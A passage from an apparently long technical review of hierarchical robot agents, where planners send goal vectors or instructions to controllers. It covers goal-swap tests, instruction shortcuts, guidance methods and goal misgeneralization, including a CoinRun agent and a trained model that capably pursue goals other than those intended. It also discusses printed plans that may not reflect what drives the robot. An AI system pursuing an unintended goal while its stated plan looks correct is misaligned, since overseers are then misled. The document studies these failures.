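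Ten bins worked best on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Average success was 79.0% with two bins, 97.2% with ten, 94.9% with 50 and 93.9% with 100. The researchers think two bins give the controller too little guidance, while very fine bins make the planner's job too hard. The best-performing code was therefore short enough that a person could learn to read it. When the planner issued bins for 25 steps at a time, success fell only to 95.3%.

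The controller also appears to depend on the bins. In the equations for the full system, the controller's inputs are its camera features, the coarse movement and a noisy action to refine, so the instruction reaches it only through the bins. On LIBERO tasks with several possible goals in the same scene, the system succeeded 38.6% of the time with two bins and 98.0% with ten. This evidence is indirect because the researchers retrained the system for each number of bins instead of changing the bins given to a single controller.

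An engineer can read the bins as physical quantities, like HIRO's goals, but the bins describe the next few movements, not their purpose. If a cup and a knife lie next to each other, the bins for reaching towards them may be identical until the last moment. Wei and colleagues call their interface transparent because the coarse movements have a clear physical meaning, but their experiments measure success and speed, not how well people can anticipate the robot. A nearest-word list might show sooner that the robot is reaching for the cup, but the engineer would be less sure that the controller is using that information.

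### Which layer the vector comes from

Hidden states differ from layer to layer, so designers also have to choose which layer supplies the goal. In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice by training a separate controller on the output of each layer. They used three vision-language models, two benchmarks and three training runs per configuration, and left the models unchanged. The controllers received hidden states for many tokens, not a single vector.

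| Model | Benchmark | Best layer | Success with best layer | Success with deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, 28 layers | LIBERO | 15 | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Cosmos, 28 layers | CALVIN | 11 | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 28 layers | LIBERO | 3 | 76.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, 28 layers | CALVIN | 16 | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| ABot, 36 layers | LIBERO | 31 | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| ABot, 36 layers | CALVIN | 12 | 66.1% | 48.8% |

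The deepest layer was never the best, and 47 of 54 combinations of layers did worse than the best single layer. *V-Link*, another 2026 study of VLAs, similarly reports that passing on only the final layer's features limits the controller's access to the 3D geometry it needs for precise work.

These results complicate reading a goal by finding its nearest word. An earlier layer can give the controller a better goal, but the model's word vectors are designed to match the last layer, so comparing them directly with that earlier layer's hidden states may be misleading.

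Testing every layer took between 94 and 153 GPU-hours per model and benchmark, so Liu and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose. Their theory treats a good interface as one that maximises

I(Z; A) − α·I(Z; X | A),

where Z is the layer's output, A the correct action, X the model's input and α a constant. The first term is the information that Z contains about the action. The second is what Z contains about the input beyond what the action reveals, which they count as noise.

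In practice, a matching test called InfoNCE scores each layer. A small network gets one action and several layer outputs, and has to pick the output that belongs with that action. Controllers using the top-scoring layer were on average 3.71 percentage points worse than those using the layer that worked best. Always choosing the deepest layer made them 17.89 points worse.

The study measures how useful the layers are for predicting actions, not whether people can understand them. The second term treats some readable information as noise. If the correct movement is the same whether a cup is red or blue, a good interface by this standard leaves out the colour, although an observer might want to know it.

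The theory also shows why the amount of information in a layer can't alone explain how well a controller works. Each layer computes its output entirely from the previous one, so a deeper layer can't contain more information about the correct action than a shallower one. Yet for Qwen on CALVIN, layer 16 gave better controllers than any of the 15 layers before it. Some of the information in the earlier layers must have been in a form that the controller couldn't easily use. A person trying to read a vector also needs the information in a usable form, which may differ from the form the controller needs.

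### When the planner also prints a plan

A language-model planner can produce both a written plan and goal vectors. The written plan is much easier to read than a vector of 4,096 numbers, but the controller may never receive the text, as in the Minecraft agent of *TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

The plan and the vector can disagree even though they come from the same network. Suppose a planner learns to print "pick up the red block", and in the training recordings the red block is always the one nearest the gripper. The vector could come to mean "pick up the nearest block" without any loss of accuracy on those recordings. The printed plan would match the controller's behavior throughout training, but the first time a blue block was closer, the controller would reach for the blue block instead of the red one in the plan.

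The order of the outputs also matters. In Latent Codes as Bridges, the special token comes after the description, so the model can use the description when it computes the vector. Editing the description and then recomputing the vector could therefore change what the robot does, but an edit made after the vector has gone to the controller has no effect.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a strict standard for robots that write out their reasoning. If someone changes the stated decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car should turn right, and the original camera image should not restore the old decision through another route in the network. A model can choose an action by another route and produce a matching explanation, so agreement between the text and the action is not enough. In 200 driving examples, Foutter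 and colleagues found that further training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* shows how to run such a test when the written text is an input to the actions. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm instructions that named the wrong object. In one condition, the model wrote its reasoning from the wrong instruction. In the other, they replaced that reasoning with what the model writes when given the correct instruction. The instruction was wrong in both conditions, but the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, a little over half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction. The text therefore influenced the robot's actions but didn't fully determine them.

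The same approach would work for a planner that prints a plan and then computes a goal vector from it. The scene should contain a red and a blue block, both within reach, so that the image doesn't determine which one to pick up. The experimenter changes "red" to "blue" in the printed plan, leaves the instruction and image alone, recomputes the vector and records which block the arm picks up. Because any edit might disrupt the planner, the control is a reworded plan that still names the red block. If the arm switches to the blue block only when the plan names it, the plan influences the vector.

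The vector may still contain information that the plan leaves out. To check, the experimenter can keep the printed plan fixed and change the instruction from "pick up the red block gently" to "pick up the red block quickly". If the arm then moves faster, the vector is carrying information about speed that is missing from the plan.

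## Testing whether the controller uses its goal

Replacing a goal vector has no effect on a robot whose controller ignores it. This can happen even when the planner works perfectly.

### How training can make the goal redundant

If every training run in a corridor ends at the same door, as in the earlier example, the controller can succeed without reading its goal.

Information theory limits how much a goal can help. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(G|S) is the uncertainty about the goal G that remains after observing the state S. The conditional mutual information I(A;G|S) is the amount that the goal adds to a prediction of the action A when the state is already available. If the goals come from a finite list of tasks, then

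I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A) ≤ H(G|S).

The inequality holds because H(G|S,A), the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing both the scene and the action, can't be negative. When the scene reveals the goal completely, H(G|S) is zero and the goal adds no information about the action. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *LangForce* to explain why robots ignore instructions. They point out that people usually record robot data by repeating one task many times in a fixed scene.

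If a kitchen robot puts a bowl on the stove in 90% of the training recordings and in a drawer in the other 10%, the goal carries −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A controller that always chooses the stove is right 90% of the time in training, but only 50% of the time once people request both tasks equally often. If the recordings had been split evenly, the goal would have carried a full bit, and the same controller would have failed half the time in training, so its designers would notice.

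Those 0.47 bits are also the total for the whole episode. Over 100 actions, a controller that can see its past movements therefore gains at most 0.0047 bits per action from the goal, on average. Once the arm has set off towards the stove, its position reveals the task, and the goal adds almost nothing to later decisions.

*APT* (2026) derives that if H(G|S) is at most ε, the best policy that sees only the scene has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also gets the instruction. The scene-only policy is also simpler, so *APT* argues that training a controller from random weights tends to produce a scene-only policy.

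Training may reward use of the goal only weakly, according to this argument, but that doesn't prove a given controller ignores its goal. In the kitchen example, the best possible controller still reads the goal, because it has no other way to get the remaining 10% right. An experiment is needed to find out whether a trained controller does too.

### The goal swap test

In a goal swap test, the experimenter changes only the goal given to a trained controller. The starting state stays the same, and ideally so does any random noise the controller uses to generate actions. If the behaviour doesn't change, the controller isn't using the goal in that situation.

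The result depends on which goal the experimenter substitutes. An empty goal shows how much the controller can do from the scene alone, but it may be an input that never occurred in training, so a drop in success could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing goal. A goal for another task that is possible in the same scene is more informative, because the experimenter can count how often the robot does the new task, the old task or neither. In the kitchen example, a controller that ignores its goal would keep putting the bowl on the stove even when the goal was the drawer.

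*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* shows how much the result depends on the way the instruction is changed. The behavior of its two VLAs changed a lot when instructions were empty or had different directional words, but much less when instructions were rephrased or named objects that weren't there. The same models could therefore seem to depend heavily on language if tested only with empty instructions, but not if tested only with the names of absent objects.

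*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on goal vectors, in Minecraft. It trained a controller whose goals are vectors that a network called MineCLIP computes from short video clips. It then ran the controller with 11 goals, such as digging or swimming, and measured how close each episode came to all 11. With two exceptions, the agent came closest to a goal when it was pursuing that goal. The exceptions were mix-ups between similar activities (digging with collecting dirt, and swimming with going underwater). This is good evidence that the vectors steer behaviour. But MineCLIP both produced the goals and scored the episodes, so the test would miss any difference that MineCLIP doesn't represent.

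### TaskFrame with the right goal, no goal and the wrong goal

Wang and colleagues published a more direct test in October 2026, using their Minecraft agent TaskFrame. It works as follows.

1. The planner, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, receives one frame of the game and an instruction such as "collect oak logs across the river". It runs once per task.
2. It writes an ordered list of simpler steps and ends each step with a special goal token.
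3. The hidden state at each goal token becomes the goal vector for that step, and the system stores it.
4. Twenty times per second, the controller combines the current goal vector with about one second of recent frames and actions. It then chooses key presses, mouse buttons and a camera movement.

A person can read the list of steps, but the controller receives only the vectors. The planner computes each vector from the step's wording, the image, the original instruction and the earlier steps, so a vector can contain information that the wording doesn't.

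Wang and colleagues first trained the planner to split tasks into steps, partly by reinforcement learning that rewarded plans with the right number of steps in a workable order. Separately, they trained the controller on about 100 hours of human play, using goal vectors from a general-purpose vision-language model. They then replaced that model with the planner and trained both parts together to predict the players' actions. In this stage the planner read one step at a time, without the rest of the plan. When the agent runs, the goal vectors come from the middle of a longer text, so they may differ somewhat from the ones the controller trained on.

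In the swap test, the agent starts with a sword in hand and four animals of the target kind a few blocks in front of it. It has 400 steps, or 20 seconds, to kill one. The trained model stays the same throughout.

| Goal supplied | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Zombie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct goal | 67% | 58% | 42% | 35% | 51% |
| Correct goal, computed without the image | 50% | 42% | 25% | 8% | 31% |
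| Empty goal | 42% | 33% | 17% | 8% | 25% |
| Goal for a different task, such as mining | 25% | 17% | 8% | 0% | 13% |

If the controller ignored its goal, the rows would be about the same. The 25% with an empty goal shows how much the scene contributes, since an agent holding a sword in front of animals often attacks them. The drop from 25% to 13% suggests that a mining goal suppresses some of the attacks that the scene alone would have triggered. This drop is hard to explain if the controller merely works worse without a familiar goal.

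Wang and colleagues conclude that the controller actively follows its goal. It would be a stretch to conclude that it follows goals precisely.

 

The published results don't include how often the agent started mining when it had a mining goal. All four animals were of the target kind, so the test can't show whether "kill the cow" makes the agent choose a cow over a sheep. Putting cows and sheep in the same field and changing only the animal in the goal would test this.

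Success also fell by 20 points when the planner computed the goal without seeing the image. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that visual information in the goal helps. As with OpenHelix, though, success may have fallen only because removing the image disturbed the planner's hidden states.

### Sending the controller text instead

TaskFrame's written steps would be more useful for oversight if the controller acted on them. Wang and colleagues compared the two interfaces on 50 recordings of human play that neither the planner nor the controller had trained on. The model had to predict each player's actions, scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false actions.

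| What the controller received | Keys (F1) | Mouse buttons (F1) | Camera error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0.16 | 0.32 | 6.8° |
| Planner's steps as text | 0.24 | 0.45 | 5.9° |
| Planner's goal vectors | 0.27 | 0.49 | 5.6° |
| Correct steps from the annotations | 0.29 | 0.52 | 5.4° |

On all three measures, text achieved about three quarters of the improvement that vectors did. The comparison put text at a disadvantage, because the text version used the controller from before the joint training, and its text encoder had never processed the planner's output. A controller trained jointly on text might close the rest of the gap, but Wang and colleagues didn't try one. A readable interface could therefore perform only slightly worse, at least at predicting recorded actions. They didn't compare the two interfaces in live play.

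TaskFrame also can't detect when it has finished a step, so an outside program has to switch to the next goal, and it doesn't revise the plan after a failure. The controller's one-second memory makes searching difficult. When the agent had to find stone from a random starting point, it failed every time, while an earlier agent, JARVIS-VLA-7B, succeeded in 17% of trials. All the experiments were in Minecraft. The live tests covered only single steps, such as killing a cow, so they don't show how well the agent carries out a whole plan.

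### Readable targets that had no effect

A goal can be easy to read and still have no effect on the controller's actions. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a robot system whose planner outputs waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper is open or closed, and the number of steps to get there. An engineer can read these values directly, as with HIRO's goals. But the controller also receives the camera images and the instruction.

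Xie and colleagues erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position while keeping the images, instruction and random noise fixed. They measured the resulting change in the controller's actions as a percentage of the change caused by drawing new random noise. They also ran 500 full episodes with and without the targets.

| How the controller receives the target | Change in actions when erased | Success with targets | Success lost when erased |
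|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Fed into every layer | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Fed into every layer, with restrictions | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

In the ordinary version, the targets had almost no influence on the controller's actions. Swapping the camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise level and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%, so the controller was getting the task from the image and the instruction.

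An observer might not have noticed anything wrong, because the planner and controller both had the images and the instruction. The planner's targets could therefore match where the arm went without causing it to go there. A goal can help someone predict a robot's behaviour without giving them a way to change it, and only an intervention can show whether the controller uses the goal.

Feeding the target into every layer caused the opposite problem. In the recordings, the displacement from the arm to its target is roughly the sum of the movements the controller is learning to produce, so the controller could fit the training data from the target alone and made little use of the images to correct its course. Xie and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the targets during training, replacing them with a blank 15% of the time, and cutting off the extra route during the final refinement of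 each action.

The 348% result shows why a controller shouldn't be judged only by how strongly it reacts to a swap. The repaired version has limits too, since it still succeeded in about 89% of episodes with every target erased. Xie and colleagues also didn't measure whether the arm would go to a different target if given one, and they trained each version only once.

### When the instruction conflicts with the scene

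Most experiments on ignored goals, including those in *LangForce* and the LIBERO-CF benchmark described below, change a written instruction rather than a goal vector. Their results therefore apply to goal vectors only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the information limit applies to any input that specifies the task. But a goal vector can carry details that an instruction leaves out, and those may be harder to infer from the scene.

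Lian and colleagues trained a robot model on 24 simulated tabletop tasks without instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. The model could evidently infer most of what it needed to know from the scenes.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took models trained with instructions and tested them without any. Both groups used LIBERO, whose tasks come in four suites. With instructions, every model in this table succeeded 85% to 99% of the time on every suite.

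| LIBERO suite | Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

In the Goal suite, by contrast, all ten tasks share the same scene, so the instruction carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and three of the four models came very close to that rate.

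π0 looks like the most attentive to instructions, since it did badly without them even where the scene was enough. But Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that pair familiar LIBERO scenes with new instructions the robot could feasibly carry out, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background. They recorded whether each model did the requested task or the one it had trained on in that scene.

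| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the original training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

π0 mostly failed when it had no instruction, yet it completed the original task 45% of the time when the instruction was for something else. Removing an instruction and changing it can therefore give quite different impressions of the same model.

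To check whether the low scores on requested tasks reflected a lack of skill, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it had the skill for many tasks it had failed when the original object was present. This resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

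The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one each for the left and right cups. The instruction carried about 0.53 bits by the earlier formula. When they asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. In another test, they asked it to put only an apple on a tray, and it often added a banana because the training task had included both.

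A change in behaviour after a swap doesn't prove that the controller has understood the new goal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept the scene the same and asked six VLAs for a different object. Three still went to the original task's location. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in which the word "red" triggers a downward movement, wherever the red object is. A swap test should therefore record which object the robot reaches as well as whether its path changes.

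### Amplifying the goal's influence

If a goal has some influence on the controller but too little, a program can amplify it. Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, computes each action twice and combines the results:

a = a_u + w(a_c − a_u),

where a_c is the action predicted with the instruction, a_u is the action predicted without it, and w sets the strength. With w = 1 the formula gives the controller's normal action, and a larger w exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes.

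Suppose a robot has trained mostly on reaching for the left of two cups. Without an instruction, it moves its gripper 4 cm to the left, so a_u is −4. When someone asks for the cup on the right, it moves only 1 cm to the left, so a_c is −1. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, which isn't enough to reverse it. With w = 1.5, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the right. With w = 3, it moves 5 cm to the right, which may be too far. Fang and colleagues found that excessive guidance made the robot's movements less accurate.

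The term a_u comes either from the same model given an empty instruction, which needs no training, or from a second model trained on the scene alone. These are the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF with w = 1.5.

| Version | Requested task | Original task |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Same model with an empty instruction | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate scene-only model | 21.7% | 36.2% |

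Guidance reduced the unwanted behaviour much more than it increased the requested behaviour. Even the best version did the original task more often than the requested one. OpenVLA-OFT, which had relied most on the scene, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. On the real robot, guidance with a separate model raised success by an average of 17.2 points, but when asked for the left cup, the robot still went for the middle one in seven of ten trials. Computing each set of actions took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80.

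Fang and colleagues report that guidance preserved performance on the original tasks in their real-robot tests. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that the training-free version lowered π0.5's success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that amplifying the whole instruction can strengthen the wrong response. In π0.5, the instruction influences the action by two routes. One goes through the image and helps the model find the named object, while the other goes straight to the action and pulls the arm towards the object's old location. In 200 trials, the arm reached a moved object 29 times with both routes intact, 0 times with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked. Their method amplifies the image route and suppresses the direct one. It raised success on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% and kept 95.2%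 success on the ordinary tasks. On LIBERO-CF, its overall success rate was about the same as that of counterfactual action guidance.

Guidance has also worked on goal vectors. Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 often ignored its goal and fell back on behaviour from its earlier training. They left the goal out of 10% of the training examples, so that the same network could also predict actions without one, and then applied an equivalent formula to its action scores. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood. It performed best with w between about 6 and 8, and worse above that range.

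Leaving out the instruction during training had the opposite effect in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Even with guidance, a version of π0.5 trained this way completed only 3.7% of the requested tasks in one LIBERO-CF suite, compared with 24.4% for the original model. This may be because a Minecraft scene can lead to many goals, so STEVE-1 still needed its goal vector in the 90% of training examples that included it, whereas in most LIBERO scenes, leaving out the instruction only made the shortcut easier to learn.

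Guidance has no effect if the controller ignores its goal completely, because a_c then equals a_u and the formula gives a_u for every value of w. Only training can fix this. Lian and colleagues add a training term that rewards the model when its action features help identify the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals. This raised success on their 24 tabletop tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces the shortcut to early layers of the network, where visual cues shift the action towards the familiar task, and proposes a training method called task scrubbing that encourages the model to use language.

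Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution and recommend recording several tasks in the same scene. Even a few such recordings can help. With no demonstrations of the left cup, Fang and colleagues' robot never picked it up in ten trials, with or without guidance. With two demonstrations, it succeeded four times without guidance and eight times with it.

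## Goals the controller misreads or cannot reach

A controller can respond to its goal and still fail to carry it out. Suppose a kitchen robot's planner issues a goal vector that stands for a sealed can of soup on the table. In training, the soup was always on the left shelf, but today it is on the right one. The controller might competently pursue something other than its goal, such as fetching a can of beans from the left shelf. It might go to the right shelf but keep dropping the soup because it lacks the skill to grip the can. Or the goal might be impossible for any controller because someone has already opened the only can.

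An observer who sees only the goal vector would notice nothing unusual when the robot brings beans or drops the can, because the vector is the same as in a successful attempt. The vector would also look normal if the can was already open, and the observer would need to know the current state of the kitchen to see that the goal was unreachable. The vector alone shows the problem only if it describes something impossible, such as two cans in the same spot.

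An observer who watched the goals over time could tell that something had gone wrong, but not whether the robot needs different training data, more practice or a new goal. HIRO updates the remaining distance to the target at every step, and that distance would stop shrinking in all three situations.

### Competence at the wrong thing

Bringing the beans is an example of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues a different reward from the one it was trained on. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

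Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

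The CoinRun agent saw only the game's pixels and had no separate goal input. Only the reward identified the coin as the goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show a controller misreading a goal vector, but a controller could make the same mistake if the coin was always at the right-hand end during its training.

The same agent shows that reading one part of a system can mislead an observer about another. Besides its policy, the agent had a network that estimated future reward, and those estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, with or without a coin. Someone who read them would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

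Langosco and colleagues distinguish misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's recorded path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following a fixed rule with no aim. The comparison gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that always walked to the goal's old location, but only about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

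This calculation has to consider every possible goal, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. It is easier with a two-part agent because the intended goal is recorded. If a robot repeatedly misses that goal but ends up in the same wrong place, it is probably pursuing something else, whereas scattered endpoints more likely mean that it lacks the skill.

### Instructions that retrieve a movement

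Robots that follow written instructions make mistakes much like the one with the beans. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang et al., November 2026) describes an instruction shortcut, in which the robot responds to the instruction with a familiar movement instead of using it to find the object. In the experiment described in the previous section, π0 and π0-FAST took this shortcut, and π0.5 usually did.

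One test kept the instruction the same, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's old location. π0.5 found the moved object in 42 of 200 trials, or 29 excluding trials where the object's new position was the usual target of another task.

π0.5 often failed even though it had located the object. The researchers measured attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input, from the object's name to each part of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, π0.5's attention to the bottle at its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle. An observer who inspected π0.5's attention would rightly conclude that the network had found the bottle, but would usually be wrong to expect the arm to go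 there.

π0.5 reached moved objects more often when the researchers blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, leaving only the route through the image. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes led the arm to the same place during training, so the model had little reason to prefer one.

Zhang and colleagues' fix, Pathway-Separated Guidance, needs no retraining. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. At each step, the method computes the model's prediction three times: normally (v), with the object's name hidden from the main camera's image route, and with the direct route blocked. Subtracting each blocked prediction from v gives the effect of that route, v_g for the image route and v_d for the direct one. The method then uses

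v + 5v_g − v_d.

For example, suppose positive numbers mean movement towards the object's new position and negative numbers mean movement towards its old one. The normal prediction is −4, which becomes −5 without the image route and −1 without the direct route. So v_g is 1, v_d is −3, and the corrected movement is −4 + 5 + 3 = 4, towards the object.

Amplifying the whole instruction would make things worse here. If the two effects add up, the prediction without any instruction is −2. The guidance formula of Fang and colleagues with w = 1.5 then gives −2 + 1.5 × (−2) = −5, which is further in the wrong direction. In a similar case, whole-instruction guidance reduced the number of times π0.5 reached a can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other attempts ended at the butter that now stood where the soup had been.

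On a set of tasks with moved objects, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%. Without the guidance, π0.5 never reached a carton of milk in 50 trials; with it, π0.5 reached the carton in 46. A separate test showed that the benefit depended on how far the object had moved.

| Distance moved | First closed on the object: before | After | Completed the task: before | After |
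|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 100% | 100% | 47.5% | 85% |
| 20–30 cm | 55% | 100% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Over 30 cm | 24% | 50% | 6% | 13% |

For objects beyond 30 cm, the image route usually pointed in the right direction, but its effect was too weak. When the researchers replaced that effect with a push in the object's true direction, the arm reached 81% of these objects. When the instruction named a bottle of barbecue sauce, attention showed little preference for it, and the method didn't help.

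All six VLAs were given an explicit goal, but as a written instruction rather than a vector from a separate planner. Whether a controller given a goal vector would learn the same shortcut probably depends on what the vector contains. If it contains the object's coordinates, they change when the object moves, so the controller could treat the new location as the old one only by ignoring part of its goal. OpenHelix's vector hardly changed as the block moved, so its controller has to find the block itself and could learn a habitual movement instead.

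### Finding the situations that expose a wrong goal

Guidance cannot amplify an ability that the model lacks, as in the barbecue sauce example. The alternative is to train on scenes where the habit and the goal lead to different places, but designers may not know which scenes those are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a program to search for them.

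Their method relies on regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level θ and the score of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected score and the maximum covers all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training lets an adversary choose the levels where regret is highest, and trains the policy to keep even that regret low.

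Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so ordinary training does little to change its behavior. But in a level where the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse never finds it, its regret is 1. An adversary that looks for high-regret levels would keep choosing ones like this until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

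Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible, and levels that separate the cheese from the corner make up a share of ε or less, some policies that meet this standard still pursue the corner. By contrast, a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum scores at most ε below the best possible on any mix of the available levels, however rare the levels that separate the two were in training.

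In practice, the program can only estimate regret. It stores the levels where regret seems highest and replays them more often. A stronger version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. In tests with ordinary training in three grid worlds, the mouse misgeneralized unless enough levels separated the true goal from the substitute. The share needed was about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible score exactly, it worked well in all three worlds at every share tested, down to 0.001%.

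In a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the best score so far as an estimate of the best possible score, instead of calculating the best possible score exactly. The mouse rarely got a high score by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimate was a poor guide to how much better the mouse could do. The method also requires a reward that is still correct in unusual levels, and a way to train in those levels.

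Like the CoinRun agent, the mouse had no goal input. For a two-part agent, the adversary could choose both the scene and the goal. Regret would be a better criterion for choosing them than the controller's final distance from the goal, because a controller that gets as close as possible to an unreachable goal has zero regret. An adversary that looked only for large distances would fill the training set with goals that no controller could reach.

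### States that cannot exist and states that are gone

Planners issue unreachable goals even without an adversary. In the ICML paper *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose planners use a generative model to propose states to aim for. Some of these states are impossible, and others are possible but the agent can no longer reach them.

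To study both, they built a grid world called SwordShieldMonster. The agent moves one square at a time and has to find a sword and a shield, then reach a monster. The episode ends if the agent enters lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent can't drop an item, so once it holds the sword, it can no longer reach any state in which it has no sword. A picture of the grid with no agent in it is an example of a state that cannot exist.

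About 3% of the goals the generator proposed were states that cannot exist, and about 5% were states the agent could no longer reach. The risk to a plan can be much higher, because a planner compares many candidates and may choose a bad one that looks like a shortcut. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 candidates is unreachable is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%.

Zhao and colleagues tested two agents that had explicit goals. Skipper's planner builds a network of candidate states, estimates how easily the agent can travel between them, and picks the next one to aim for. LEAP's planner searches for a complete sequence of subgoals and gives the controller the first. LEAP is more fragile because a single unreachable subgoal spoils its whole sequence, while Skipper can fall back on other candidates (Zhao, 2025, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement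 Learning*).

### A network that estimates whether a goal is reachable

Their remedy is a feasibility evaluator, an extra network that learns to predict how many steps the agent will need to reach a goal. It is trained on the agent's behavior, so the designs of the planner and controller don't have to change.

1. The evaluator takes a recorded step, in which the agent moved from state s to state s′, and pairs it with a goal g. Half of these goals are states from the same episode, a quarter are states from any past episode of the same task, and a quarter are new proposals from the generator.
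2. It updates its estimate D of the number of steps needed by the rule D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g). If s′ satisfies the goal, D(s′, g) is 0. If the episode ended at s′ without satisfying the goal, D(s′, g) is infinite.
3. Instead of a single number, it outputs probabilities for 16 bins. The first 15 bins stand for reaching the goal in exactly 1 to 15 steps, and the last covers everything longer, including never.
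4. During planning, adding up the bins within the time allowed gives the probability that the agent will reach the goal. The planner can then reject a goal with a low probability.

Suppose the agent has five steps to reach a goal. For one goal, the evaluator gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 for reaching it in three, four and five steps, so the probability of success is 0.9. For another goal, in which the agent no longer has the sword it now holds, the evaluator puts 0.98 in the last bin, so the probability of success is at most 0.02. If the minimum acceptable probability is 5%, the planner keeps the first goal and rejects the second.

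The evaluator learns through its update rule that a goal is unreachable. The estimate for such a goal never returns to 0, so each update adds another step and raises the estimate.

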